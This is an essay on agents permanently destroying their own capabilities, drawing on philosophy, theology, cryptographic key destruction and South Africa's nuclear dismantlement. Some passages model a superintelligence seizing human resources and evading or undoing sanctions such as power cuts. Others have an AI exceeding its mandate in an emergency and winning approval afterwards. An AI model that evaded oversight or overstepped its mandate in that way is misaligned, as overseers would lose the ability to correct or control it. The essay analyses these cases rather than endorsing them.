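# Destroying one's own capabilities as a form of irreversible restraint

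## What it means for a powerful agent to disable itself for good

In self-disablement, an agent deliberately destroys its own means of acting. The agent can be a person, a government, a company or an AI system, and it may destroy knowledge, equipment or the password that gives access to either. Even a sincere decision not to use a power does not count, because the agent can later reverse it.

Agents consider disabling themselves because they can release themselves from their own promises. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that a sovereign is not subject to civil law, since whoever can make and repeal laws can get free of any that become troublesome, and anyone who can get free at will is already free. Nobody can be under an obligation only to himself, Hobbes wrote, "because he that can bind, can release". The same applies to a state that pledges never to use a weapon it keeps in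 storage, or an AI system that assures people it will leave them alone. The pledge may well hold, but only for as long as the agent wants it to, and the people it is meant to reassure know that.

So some agents have a reason to get rid of the power itself. A benevolent superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly everything) might want people to govern themselves, and might conclude that they cannot really do so while it is able to overrule them. A state on course to build very powerful AI might want to keep its rivals from attacking first out of fear of what it would do once it had that AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines this case for the United States. An issuer of money might want people to trust its coin, which they have little reason to do while the issuer can secretly make more.

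For the state and the issuer, the destruction has to be visible as well as real. Schelling (1956) remarked in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a commitment gives up flexibility needlessly unless the other side can see and understand it. But if the superintelligence wants people to be free of it, real destruction would achieve most of that even if nobody noticed, while a convincing fake would defeat the purpose.

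### Choice, penalty and inability

An agent can hold back because it chooses to, because something would punish it, or because it can no longer do otherwise.

A kind master may choose never to give a slave an unwelcome order, but the slave still depends on the master's mood. Philosophers in the civic republican tradition treat this as a clear case of unfreedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on republicanism describes their idea of political liberty as non-domination, or independence from arbitrary power, and its entry on domination describes a dominating power as one whose use is up to the master. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies the test of Philip Pettit, a leading modern republican, to a superintelligence with a role in government. The test is whether an agent has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere, even if it has never interfered.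 A superintelligence far beyond its overseers has that capacity however well it behaves. The usual remedies for domination are tighter oversight, narrower mandates and new officials, but they don't solve this problem because they leave the gap in ability unchanged.

The gap can also shift power to the AI without anyone's ill will. Legislatures that see the AI doing better than they do may lawfully give it control of one field after another. In an emergency, it may exceed its mandate, succeed, and get approval afterwards. An AI that intended only to stand by would have to keep refusing requests to do more indefinitely, including some from people in real distress.

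Someone who thinks of liberty as only the absence of interference will see nothing wrong with a superintelligence that never interferes, and will ask why it should destroy abilities that might cure diseases. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* replies that communities may legitimately prefer to govern themselves even when the results are worse, because taking part has value in itself. People disagree about whether that value justifies forgoing the cures. The motives of the state and the issuer do not depend on the answer.

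Self-interest, too, can lead a strong agent to choose restraint. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, models a superintelligence that cares nothing for humans, has no rival, fears no punishment and wants the zinc that humans produce. It can seize everything at once, worth *S*, after which the discouraged humans produce so little that it gets only *s* in each later period. Or it can tax them and get a middling amount *T* every time. If δ is the weight it gives to the next period relative to the present one, taxing pays as long as

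δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

With *S* = 10, *T* = 4 and *s* = 1 (invented numbers), the agent holds back if δ is at least two thirds. If *S* rises to 40 and the rest stay the same, δ must be at least 0.92. Thompson expects a digital agent with no natural lifespan to be patient enough, and adds that it might commit itself to a fixed tax schedule or a hard cap, since people produce more when they trust the cap. That may be right, but something has to enforce the cap, or Hobbes's objection applies again.

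An agent can back a commitment with a penalty. In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000, and the seller knows this valuation. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. But a penalty binds only if whoever collects it won't waive it, and Schelling saw that the seller could pay the third party a modest sum to call off the bet.

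There may be nobody who can enforce a penalty against a superintelligence. In another version of Thompson's model, governments can fine the AI or cut its electricity. The threat works only if punishing the AI harms humans less than the theft does, and it fails once the AI can evade or undo any sanction. Patell and Guest see a related weakness in national promises, because a state may have far more power and different aims by the time it has to keep them.

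*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes "soft" commitment devices, which penalize an option, from "hard" ones, which remove it, as when an invading force burns its boats so that it can't retreat. Patell and Guest call a hard device between states a foreclosure guarantee, an action that makes a later abuse of power impossible or very difficult instead of just penalizing it. They would accept a reliable guarantee about either what an AI system can do or what it is disposed to do, but only the first is self-disablement. An AI system that refuses to design weapons still has the ability, and anyone with access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) can cheaply remove the refusals.

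*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* also lists lack of capability as one way a superintelligence could stay within its constraints, along with sound values and an architecture it could not get around, however clever it was. The obvious objection is that the machine was given a part in government only because of its capability. That objection doesn't apply to an agent that wants to leave government.

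### Four means, and what each leaves behind

An agent that wants to give up a power has roughly four ways to do it. It can delete knowledge, as an office does when it shreds its only copy of a file. It can dismantle the physical infrastructure it acts through, like a farmer who fills in a well and still knows all about wells but has no water. It can apply a time-lock, which strictly means encryption that opens only after a set amount of step-by-step computation or at a set date. An everyday equivalent is a bank vault that the manager cannot open before nine in the morning. Or it can destroy a key and leave whatever the key protected in place.

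People use key destruction, often without knowing it, when they wipe a lost phone remotely. The phone stores scrambled data, and the command erases the short key needed to unscramble it. According to *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, erasing the key typically takes a fraction of a second, an advantage that grows with the size of the storage.

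The farmer can dig again next spring, and someone who read the shredded file may remember most of it. A time-lock removes a capability only until a set date, which suits an agent that needs to be out of action for a while. Destroying a key can be the most permanent of the four, even though it leaves what the key protected intact.

### Permanent for whom

Suppose a bakery burns the only copy of its rye bread recipe, and the baker who wrote it is dead. The heirs cannot bake, so they have lost the bread for good. But a competitor with thirty years of baking experience and one of the loaves in the freezer could reproduce it in a week.

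Computer security builds this relativity into its definitions. Chandramouli and Hibbard define sanitization, the cleaning of storage media before disposal or reuse, as making access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort". They grade the methods by the opponent. Clearing a drive stops someone who uses only the ordinary interface, such as the next owner of a second-hand phone. Purging it stops a laboratory with the best techniques available, such as one working for a national government, and leaves the drive potentially reusable. Destroying it stops the same laboratory but also ruins the drive. A factory reset may therefore put data permanently out of reach of the phone's buyer, while an intelligence service could recover it in a week.

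A permanent loss is one that no remaining agent is both able and willing to reverse. If the competitor could bake rye bread but sees no money in it, the bread stays lost. The opposite is regrowth, the recovery of a destroyed capability by the agent itself, a successor or someone else. A successor is another agent or system, built by the first agent or by others, that can do what the first gave up. Nobody can establish that a loss is permanent just by inspecting what was destroyed. One also has to know who is left, what they want and what they can do, including what they will be able to do in twenty years.

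### Proofs and coin tosses

Whether an agent has disabled itself for good depends largely on what it destroyed. Some knowledge is derivable, meaning that people can work it out again from nature, mathematics or surviving records. If someone deleted every copy of the proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, a good student might work it out again in an afternoon and could check that it was right. The physics of a bomb is also derivable, though at vastly greater expense, because the experiments would give the same results again.

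Suppose someone tosses a coin 128 times, writes down the results and burns the paper. The list was a random secret, meaning information chosen by chance that no one can reconstruct by reasoning about the world. One can only guess, and there are 2<sup>128</sup> possible lists, about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. A machine that tried a billion billion every second would need about eleven trillion years to try them all. It would also need a way to recognize the right one. If the tosses served as an encryption key, the machine could test each guess on the encrypted file, since the right key would make it readable. The machine can't tell a right guess from a wrong one if nothing that depended on the list survives.

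A superintelligence that deletes its knowledge of chemistry could still work it out again, but if it destroys the only record of a series of coin tosses, its intelligence won't help it recover the results.

This works only if the key is truly random, which a birthday is not, and long enough, since an attacker can guess a four-digit PIN within ten thousand tries. The encryption method must also be as strong as the key because, as Chandramouli and Hibbard point out, the effort of breaking in depends on whichever is weaker. A flaw in the method is mathematical, so a clever enough agent can find it. The largest limitation is that many powers cannot be locked behind a key at all. An agent can encrypt a file of designs, but it is much less clear how it could encrypt its own talent for designing things.

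### What may survive

An agent that has burnt, smashed or deleted everything it meant to may still have left enough for regrowth:

- The general ability to learn. Patell and Guest warn that dangerous capabilities may appear as a by-product when AI systems become more capable overall, so that keeping them out takes active removal or suppression. An agent that deletes a skill and keeps the faculty that acquired it has the same problem.
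- Records. A single backup of a key, or a copy left with a third party for safekeeping, can undo a key destruction completely. Written records of a craft are less dangerous than they look, because they seldom capture tacit knowledge, the skill held in people and practice that nobody has fully written down.
- Physical traces. A drive that offers its owner 900 gigabytes may contain 1,024, and old data can sit in the part that the owner has no way to address. Even a filled-in well shows the next farmer where to dig.
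- Other holders. These include rivals, former colleagues, an AI system that nobody declared, and a successor that the first system helped to build before it gave anything up. Inventions that it left behind may also do the work it can no longer do.
- The wish to have the capability back. An agent that still wants the power will go looking for it and will use whatever else survived. Where the wish has gone, the records and the people who can read them may lie idle for decades.

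Assessing any act of self-disablement requires knowing whether the capability can regrow, given who and what remains, and how much must be destroyed to prevent that. The second question makes sense only if there is a recovery threshold, a level of remaining capability below which an agent declines or stagnates instead of regrowing.

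## An all-powerful being that gives up its power

An omnipotent being is the extreme case of self-disablement, because it could presumably remake anything it destroyed. Philosophers of religion have argued over whether such a being can make anything impossible for itself. Some theologians have taught that God did something like this in creating the world or becoming human.

### Mackie's paradox

In *Evil and Omnipotence*, the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie (1955) attacked a common answer to the problem of evil, that evil comes from human free will and so is not God's doing. He asked why a God who can control human wills doesn't step in when he sees someone beginning to choose wrongly. A wholly good God would hold back only if the freedom of a wicked choice outweighed its wickedness, he argued, and believers do not talk about sin that way. Mackie concluded that the free will defence needs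 a God who made people so free that he cannot control them.

Can an omnipotent being make things that it cannot afterwards control? If it can, there is something it cannot do once it has made them, and if it can't, there is something it cannot do already. Mackie thought the question made sense, since a human mechanic can build a machine he can't control. He treated it as practically equivalent to asking whether an omnipotent being can make rules that bind itself. In the popular version, the question is whether the being can make a stone too heavy for it to lift.

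Mackie based his solution on constitutional law. He asked whether the British parliament, which was sovereign over Australia in 1899, could have passed a valid law then that left it no longer sovereign there in 1933. He separated first-order laws, which govern everyone else, from second-order laws, which govern the legislature. A parliament with unlimited authority to make second-order laws may use it to take first-order authority away from later parliaments, so no parliament can coherently be said to have unlimited authority of both kinds for all time. Mackie divided omnipotence in the same way. First-order omnipotence is unlimited power to act, and second-order omnipotence is unlimited power to decide what powers things shall have. If God always has the first, nothing ever acts independently of him. If he once had the second and used it to make some things independent, he has lacked the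 first since then. Mackie inferred that no being that continues through time can be omnipotent in a sense that includes both.

Parliament did make a law of this kind. The Statute of Westminster (1931) provided that future British laws would not extend to a dominion unless the dominion had requested and consented to them. This provision did not cover Australia until the Australian parliament adopted it in 1942, with effect from 1939. In a 1935 judgment, Lord Sankey said that Parliament could still repeal the provision as a matter of abstract law, but that this was theory and had no relation to realities. Presumably the dominions would have ignored the repeal.

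### The power to stop being omnipotent

Richard Swinburne argues in *The Coherence of Theism* (first published in 1977) that Mackie's conclusion does not follow. He defines a person P as omnipotent at a time *t* if P can bring about any logically contingent state of affairs after *t* whose description does not entail that P did not bring it about at *t*. A logically contingent state of affairs is one that might or might not obtain, so P need not be able to make red things coloured. Because of the last condition, P also need not be able to bring about, for example, an event that nobody caused.

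Suppose that P can make a stone that P could never afterwards cause to rise. P may never make it, and until P does, P has every power the definition requires, including the power to end its own omnipotence. If P makes the stone, P stops being omnipotent. A being could therefore keep both of Mackie's orders of omnipotence for ever, so long as it never gave anything else powers that it could not take back, though Swinburne asks why it should.

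Mackie's opponents answered that God gave up power so that people could be free. If so, Swinburne's reply implies that God was once omnipotent but no longer is. They can say instead that God can still revoke human freedom at any moment, but then they return to the original problem that God could have intervened and didn't.

On Swinburne's wording, an omnipotent being that makes a stone it cannot lift gives up far more than the power to lift that stone, because it must be unable to make the stone rise by any route. It must be unable to make itself stronger, make the stone lighter, or create a second being that would lift the stone on request. So it has to give up the power to restore its own power and the power to make a successor. Unlike any other agent that wants to disable itself, an omnipotent being can simply ensure that no route back exists, because that is a contingent state of affairs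 like any other.

René Descartes thought that God could do even what is logically impossible, and could have made it untrue that twice four is eight. Such a God could make a stone too heavy for himself to lift and then lift it anyway, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Omnipotence* explains. He could also take back any power he gave up. Almost no philosopher has agreed with Descartes. His view seems to imply that twice four could equal nine, since God could make it so.

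### A God omnipotent by nature

Swinburne's reply works for a being that happens to be omnipotent. But theists have traditionally held that God exists necessarily and is necessarily omnipotent at every time, which would mean that God cannot give up omnipotence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this traditional view is the only one that the stone paradox really threatens.

Swinburne has a different answer for this kind of God. An ordinary person who loses a power is still the same person, but there might be beings who would not be the individuals they are now if they later lost their omnipotence. If God is one of them, the existence of the stone would entail that God had not made it, so the definition does not require him to be able to make it. Swinburne gives this answer before discussing it fully so that nobody will think he believes God could abandon his powers.

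This keeps omnipotence coherent by denying that God can disable himself. It is harder to say whether that inability is a weakness. Swinburne himself rejects an earlier solution by Wade Savage, insisting that someone who can't make an object too heavy for himself to lift lacks an ability that plenty of people have. He quotes J. L. Cowan, who was "fairly skilful at making things but not much on muscles" and could do it easily. The philosopher Bernard Mayo imagined a being that longs for something it can't control, tries to make it, and fails every time.

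Omnipotence becomes far too easy to achieve if every agent is excused from whatever its own nature rules out. Philosophers illustrate the problem with McEar, an imaginary creature that by nature can only scratch its ear. McEar can do everything it is possible for McEar to do, so it would count as omnipotent. In 2000, Erik Wielenberg proposed that an inability should count against omnipotence only if it comes at least partly from a lack of power. By this definition McEar is not omnipotent, but a God who cannot become weak may be. This is probably close to what people mean by omnipotence, though it relies on the idea of "lack of power", which is itself hard to define.

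The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on omnipotence sets out an argument that no being could be omnipotent merely by accident. If the traditional God exists, he exists necessarily and is omnipotent by nature, and two omnipotent agents cannot exist at once. Only a being that was omnipotent by accident could give up its omnipotence, so if the argument is right, no being could do so. This is a problem only for people who already believe in the traditional God, but they are also the people most likely to say that God has limited himself. They have to explain what he gave up and what he kept, and whether he can take the power back depends mostly on what he kept.

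### Tzimtzum

Isaac Luria, a sixteenth-century Jewish mystic in Safed, taught that creation began with tzimtzum, or contraction. Luria wrote very little, and the best-known account is in *Etz Hayyim* ("Tree of Life"), by his disciple Hayyim Vital. In this account, before anything else existed, the light of the Infinite filled everything and left no room for a world. The Infinite then drew its light back in every direction from a central point, leaving an empty space, and sent in a thin line of light from which the worlds formed. Some versions add that a residue of light remained in the space, like the film of oil in an emptied bottle.

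Nothing in this story stops the light from returning. It still surrounds the space, and some of it goes back in almost at once. The space lasts as long as God keeps it open, so on a literal reading tzimtzum is a restraint that God has to maintain and could end at any time.

Shneur Zalman of Liadi, the founder of Chabad Hasidism, argued against the literal reading of tzimtzum in his *Tanya*, published in the 1790s. He argued that contraction and withdrawal happen to bodies, and God has no body. He also cited the prophet Malachi, who wrote that God does not change. In his view the light never left, and tzimtzum only hides it from creatures, who would otherwise have no sense of existing separately. If so, God has given up no power and has none to take back.

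### Kenosis

Paul's letter to the Philippians says that Christ was in the form of God but "emptied himself" and took the form of a servant, and that God then exalted him. Theologians call this emptying kenosis, from the Greek word. Lutherans of the early seventeenth century agreed that Christ kept his divine powers as a man on earth. Those at Tübingen thought he went on using them in secret, and those at Giessen thought he generally chose not to use them.

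In the nineteenth century Gottfried Thomasius, also a Lutheran, argued that the Son had given up divine powers to become human. Goroncy (2007) quotes him in *Kenoticism* as writing that the eternal Son gave himself over to a limited life in space and time "without on that account ceasing to be God". The Scottish theologian A. B. Bruce explains the reasoning in *The Humiliation of Christ*. If the Son had gone on ruling the universe while he lived as a man, he would have had two lives and two minds, one larger than the other. Christ could hardly have slept through the storm on the Sea of Galilee if he was also causing it. Thomasius therefore held that the Son gave up omnipotence, omniscience and omnipresence. He called these relative attributes, because they only express God's relation to the world, and thought God could part with them and remain God. In his view the Son kept the essential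 attributes of truth, holiness, love and absolute power, by which he meant complete freedom to determine himself.

In this scheme the Son takes back the relative attributes at the exaltation, when he returns to divine glory. Thomasius held that the Son had never entirely lost them. They had shrunk to what he called a potence, which Bruce explains as fullness drawn in to its innermost core and still in command of itself. Even in the womb and in death, the Son freely willed his own emptiness. An agent with that much control over itself can still recover everything it gave up. Thomasius's Son is weaker than the Son of the Giessen theologians, but he still remains weak only because he continues to choose it.

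W. F. Gess went further in an 1856 book, which J. A. Reubelt translated as *The Scripture Doctrine of the Person of Christ* (1870). Gess thought the distinction between relative and essential attributes was a poor foundation for the doctrine. In his account, the Son lost even his eternal awareness of who he was. His powers went into a state of rest, and he could not restart them because only that awareness could have done so.

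Bruce reports that Gess's Jesus began as a child who knew nothing of his divine nature and recovered what he had lost as he grew up. He worked out who he was partly from the Hebrew scriptures, so Gess thought he could not have done it if he had been born a Greek. He also had a kind of instinct that came from his closeness to the Father, and perhaps an occasional flash of memory. He began to understand at about the age of twelve and had full knowledge by the start of his public work, but he regained the fullness of divine life only at the end of his human development. Gess's Son therefore cannot end his weakness by deciding to. His loss is temporary because his underlying nature and the scriptures survive, and because the Father, who had always been the source of his divine life, never gave up anything.

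The theologian McCormack argues that the nineteenth-century kenotic theories all inevitably led to a change in the divine nature. They modified the old definition of Christ as one person with two natures without addressing its logical difficulty. Thomasius had hoped that his distinction between attributes would protect him from the charge that his theory changed the divine nature, and Gess gave up that protection when he rejected the distinction. The charge matters even if the Son regains everything at his exaltation, because a God who has been ignorant and weak for some thirty years is no longer a God who never changes.

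### God after Auschwitz

Hans Jonas, a German-born Jewish philosopher whose mother the Nazis murdered at Auschwitz, rejected the idea that God's surrender of power was one he could revoke. *The Concept of God after Auschwitz*, a 1984 lecture, considers the suggestion that God keeps all his power but holds it back out of respect for human freedom. Jonas replied that a good God would sometimes have broken such a rule to save people, and no miracle came at Auschwitz. He concluded that God did not intervene because he could not. Mackie had used much the same reasoning against belief in God, but Jonas kept his belief in a good God and gave up the claim that God is all-powerful. One can answer that God had reasons nobody can understand, but Jonas thought a completely unintelligible God was foreign to Judaism.

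Jonas presented his view as a myth in which God, in the beginning, gave himself over entirely to the chances of the world's development and kept no power to steer it. He acknowledged drawing on Luria's idea of tzimtzum, or divine contraction, but in his reading Luria's God must keep holding himself in, or finite things would dissolve back into him. In Jonas's version, God gives up all his power. He still suffers with his creatures, cares about them and can appeal to them, but he cannot interfere with the physical course of events.

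In Jonas's myth, God gives up the power to interfere only for as long as the world process lasts. God eventually receives himself back, changed and possibly disfigured by everything that has happened. For people living inside the process, the loss is effectively permanent, because neither they nor God can end it early.

*In the Horizon of the Powerless God*, a Slovene article on Jonas, objects that Jonas leaves events entirely to humans. It argues that his God is therefore no longer a person or even divine, and has no real relationship with the world. Jonas could answer that a God who suffers with the world is related to it. But that God can respond only by appealing to humans, and could not rescue someone who prayed for help.

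### A superintelligence that disables itself

Participants in an online forum have argued over a similar puzzle about superintelligence. One of them used a definition on which a superintelligence outperforms any group of fewer than ten billion humans. This participant argued that permanently disabling oneself is a task, so a machine that is worse at it than a human is not a superintelligence.

The other participant replied that impotence is a limitation, so nobody can be "better" at it, though an agent can be better at refraining from using its power. In this participant's view, a superintelligence that fundamentally disabled itself would stop being one, just as if it had destroyed itself. The participant agreed that a superintelligence could do this, but thought that doing so would make things worse, and that it might even have an obligation not to disable itself irreversibly.

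Distinguishing between times, as Swinburne does, removes most of the puzzle. A machine can be superintelligent and able to disable itself on Monday, and no longer be superintelligent on Tuesday. Whether it should disable itself is a separate question, since an agent may be able to do something it ought not to do, for example because people depend on its help.

The first participant also doubted the definition, because it assumes that every problem has a single level of difficulty. Self-disablement is a good reason to share that doubt, since its difficulty depends on who attempts it. A pianist can permanently end her ability to play by crushing her hands. A machine capable of almost unlimited self-improvement, which is how the second participant imagined a superintelligence, would have to remove that capacity as well as the abilities it had already produced. Greater intelligence would help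 it do this thoroughly, but would also give it much more to remove. Unlike an omnipotent being, it could not decree that nobody would restore what it had destroyed. It would have to find every backup, and once disabled, it could not stop engineers from building another machine like it.

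## South Africa dismantles its nuclear weapons

South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret in the 1970s and 1980s and took them apart in 1990 and 1991. According to *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb* (Liberman, 2001), it is the only state to have dismantled a nuclear arsenal it built itself. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up nuclear weapons, but they had inherited theirs from the Soviet Union. South Africa destroyed the devices and the plans for them. It kept the enriched uranium, which had taken the longest to make, and still has much of it.

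### The arsenal

The programme began with a study of whether nuclear explosions could be useful in mining. In 1971 a minister allowed the state's nuclear researchers, whose organization later became the Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC), to start secret work on a device. In *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites worldwide, dates the decision to build a deterrent to 1974. Waldo Stumpf (1995), who ran the AEC and chaired the committee that dismantled the weapons, says the official aim remained peaceful until about 1977.

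The weapons needed highly enriched uranium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and an enrichment plant raises that share. Uranium is highly enriched when the share is at least 20%, and weapons makers prefer about 90%. South Africa's pilot enrichment plant at Pelindaba, near Pretoria, produced its first highly enriched uranium in January 1978. Armscor, the state arms company, took over the weapons work in 1979 and finished less than one device a year, a rate that matched the supply of enriched uranium.

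By November 1989 South Africa had six complete devices and some parts of a seventh, including its uranium core. One of the six was meant only for an underground demonstration. Officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Says It Once Built Atomic Bombs* said each device was about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Stumpf said the whole programme cost less than 680 million rand over ten years, or about $200 million at 1995 exchange rates.

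The government did not plan to use the weapons in battle. The first stage of its plan was to keep others uncertain about whether it had the bomb. If Soviet-backed forces threatened South African territory, it would privately tell a power such as the United States that it did. If no help came, it would announce this publicly or carry out a test. According to Stumpf, the government never went beyond the first stage.

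### De Klerk's decision

F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and soon asked for a plan to dismantle the entire nuclear weapons program. *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session* (1993) gives his reasons. The war in Angola had reached a ceasefire, 50,000 Cuban troops were to leave that country, and the Cold War was ending. He said a nuclear deterrent had become unnecessary and was an obstacle to better foreign relations. Joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) would give South Africa access to foreign nuclear technology, but it could join only as a state without nuclear weapons.

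Apartheid was also ending, and the African National Congress (ANC) was likely to form the next government. The National Interest's *Why South Africa Built Nuclear Weapons and Gave Up Nuclear Weapons* suggests that the white government may not have wanted the ANC to inherit the bomb. De Klerk denied this, but his security officials may have seen it differently. The government left its successors hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium and the organization that had produced it, which is odd if it wanted to keep the bomb from them. But it shredded the weapons documents a year before the ANC won the first democratic election.

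| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 1989 | De Klerk approves the plan in principle and weapons production stops |
| 1 February 1990 | The pilot enrichment plant closes |
| 26 February 1990 | De Klerk orders the dismantling in writing |
| July 1990 | Work starts on taking apart the first device |
| 10 July 1991 | South Africa joins the NPT |
| 6 September 1991 | The last of the weapons uranium reaches the AEC |
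| 16 September 1991 | An agreement with the IAEA opens the country's nuclear material to inspection |
| November 1991 | Inspections begin |
| 17–23 March 1993 | Officials destroy the programme's documents on De Klerk's orders |
| 24 March 1993 | De Klerk tells parliament that the weapons existed and are gone |

South Africa dismantled its weapons in secret, as it had built them. Stumpf points out that the NPT's obligations begin only when a state joins, so South Africa had no duty to disclose weapons it no longer had. Joining was enough for the United States to lift its nuclear sanctions. But some governments suspected that South Africa was hiding uranium, and De Klerk complained that the suspicion was harming its nuclear exports. A classified brief, the CIA's *South Africa* (1993), described his speech as a bid to end the scrutiny. He also had to explain years of official denials. "It wasn't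 a lie," he told reporters, saying the aim had been to keep people uncertain.

### What went and what stayed

Armscor melted down the uranium from the devices and returned it to the AEC. It sorted the other parts by how much they revealed about the design. Workers cut up and melted the sensitive ones, detonated the explosive ones and broke the rest down into raw materials or harmless pieces. Armscor also dismantled the area where it had worked uranium metal and erased the software for its specialized test equipment. *De Klerk's bomb story 'incomplete'* (Carlin, 1993) reported official confirmation that the government had shredded all the relevant documents.

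Two shafts for underground tests remained in the Kalahari desert. The government had abandoned them in 1977 under diplomatic pressure, after foreign satellites apparently spotted the preparations. Ten years later it sent people back to inspect them and build a shed over one. In July 1993 workers filled both with sand and plugs of reinforced concrete while IAEA inspectors watched.

Armscor kept the machine tools that had shaped the uranium and explosives, cleaned them and made them available for commercial work. The AEC kept the uranium, its SAFARI-1 research reactor and much of its expertise. It also kept a larger enrichment plant, which made low-enriched fuel for the Koeberg nuclear power station until March 1995, when high costs led the AEC to stop production. In the pilot plant's old building, the AEC began developing a laser method of enrichment for civil use, under IAEA inspection. De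 Klerk told parliament that the enrichment technology and the uranium were an important asset, and that the investment had therefore not been wasted.

### Checking a destruction that was already over

When De Klerk made his announcement, IAEA inspectors had been checking South Africa's uranium for sixteen months to establish whether the country had declared all the highly enriched uranium it had ever made. VERTIC (2021), a treaty verification organization, describes this as the only practical experience of checking the output of an enrichment programme that ran outside international inspection.

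An enrichment plant does not create uranium-235, so the inspectors could compare what went in with what came out:

uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the depleted leftovers + losses.

If the right-hand side came out too small, South Africa might have hidden some of the product. But the pilot plant had filled more than 270 cylinders with depleted uranium, which together held far more uranium-235 than the highly enriched product. The operators had considered this material nearly worthless and not measured it accurately. If the cylinders held 2,000 kilograms of uranium-235 (an invented figure), a 5% measurement error would be 100 kilograms. Albright (2015), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa*, puts the uranium-235 in all the plant's highly enriched uranium at 677 kilograms, so an error of that size could hide about a seventh of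 it.

At first the two sides did not match. The inspectors reviewed many thousands of operating records, including those from shutdowns, and much of the discrepancy disappeared. They also used the records to estimate how much the plant could have produced. For example, a runaway chemical reaction had stopped the plant in August 1979, and it produced no more highly enriched uranium until July 1981. In September 1993 the IAEA found it "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amounts were consistent with both the feed and the plant's capacity.

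The declaration was not quite complete, however. In 1991 South Africa said that the plant had produced about 921 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Albright's total is about 993 kilograms, because another 70 or so turned up after the plant closed, in places such as filters and scrap. Inspectors then spent years measuring traces in thousands of waste drums, which raised the figure slightly. The discrepancy looks more like poor bookkeeping than concealment, but it suggests that a records check on such a plant could miss tens of kilograms.

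After the announcement, the IAEA brought in nuclear weapons experts to help examine what was left of the weapons programme. Transfer records indicated that Armscor had returned all the highly enriched uranium that the AEC had supplied for weapons. Log books recorded how workers had built each device, and the identification numbers on the surviving parts matched the records. But nobody had listed the parts of the demonstration device or the early experimental devices during dismantling. Staff had also kept no records of the natural and depleted uranium in the experimental devices, because they regarded it as ordinary metal. The team visited every site it asked to see and found no sign of hidden facilities or surviving sensitive parts.

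De Klerk had told parliament that an independent auditor, the physicist W. L. Mouton, had made sure that all the hardware and design information was gone. A month later, the IAEA team was shown components that Armscor had only partly destroyed. It recommended completely destroying any remaining parts, photographs and drawings that could reveal important dimensions. It also asked South Africa to keep the archive for three months in case more questions came up, then destroy it.

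By shredding the drawings, officials made the weapons harder to rebuild but also destroyed evidence about the old programme. Carlin reported that the shredding had added to doubts about the uranium and about help from other countries. According to South African History Online, some researchers still question whether South Africa disclosed everything on either subject. Inspectors could not rule out that someone had taken a copy home, and they could not erase what the engineers remembered.

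The IAEA counted a part as destroyed if nobody could measure its critical dimensions or recognize its function, or if restoring it would be no faster or cheaper than designing or building a new one. It counted a test shaft as useless if repairing it would be harder or more expensive than digging another. A state that met this standard could still build weapons again, but the remains of the old programme would give it no head start.

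### How long rebuilding would take

South Africa could probably have made nuclear weapons again fairly quickly in the early 1990s. Armscor had opened its weapons plant in May 1981 and finished its first device there nineteen months later, in December 1982. The same people, with the uranium already in store, might have needed a year or two. The IAEA's safeguards glossary estimates that a state could turn highly enriched uranium metal into finished weapon components in only seven to ten days, but this assumes that the state has working facilities and has already made and tested all the other parts, which South Africa had just destroyed.

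Rebuilding a weapon would probably take longer now. An engineer who was 35 in 1989 is 72 today, and some of the skill was never written down. The first team took six years, from getting permission to start research in 1971 to completing a device without its uranium core in 1977, and a new team might need a good part of that. Modern computers and machine tools would help, and Stumpf concluded that simple nuclear weapons are within the reach of any reasonably advanced industrial country. South Africa's civil nuclear industry has also had trouble keeping its skills. nuclear-news' *Accidents and skills shortages at Koeberg raise doubts over South Africa’s nuclear* (2026) describes problems at the country's only nuclear power station, although running a reactor takes different skills from making a weapon.

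### The uranium today

Albright estimated that South Africa had 700 to 750 kilograms of highly enriched uranium at the end of 2014. Most of it had been through the research reactor, but 220 to 250 kilograms were unused and enriched to 80% or 90%. The Center for Public Integrity's *South Africa rebuffs repeated U.S. demands that it relinquish its nuclear explosives* describes about 220 kilograms of former weapons uranium in a vault at Pelindaba, enough for half a dozen bombs. The government keeps the exact figures secret. Bloomberg's *South Africa Still Owns Highly Enriched Uranium, Netwerk24 Says* (2024) reported that the energy minister had confirmed the country still had a stockpile. According to a parliamentary answer published by the People's Assembly, South Africa has neither diluted the material nor sent it to the United States, and the IAEA monitors it remotely around the clock and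 makes unannounced visits.

South Africa used some of the uranium to fuel the research reactor and to make medical isotopes. The reactor switched to low-enriched fuel in 2009, which removed one reason for keeping the stock. In 2011, President Barack Obama asked President Jacob Zuma to convert the weapons uranium into a safer form, but did not persuade him. Stumpf told the Center for Public Integrity that giving away something so commercially valuable made no sense. A minister said in IOL's *Uranium stockpile will stay in country* that handing it over would amount to admitting that South Africa could not look after it safely. Other South Africans told the Center that keeping it gives the country the standing of a state that, like Japan, could build nuclear weapons but has none.

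Someone other than the original owner might also use the uranium. In November 2007, two armed groups broke into Pelindaba, and one group reached the alarm station before a watch officer called for help. American officials believe the raiders wanted the uranium, while the South African government calls the break-in an ordinary burglary.

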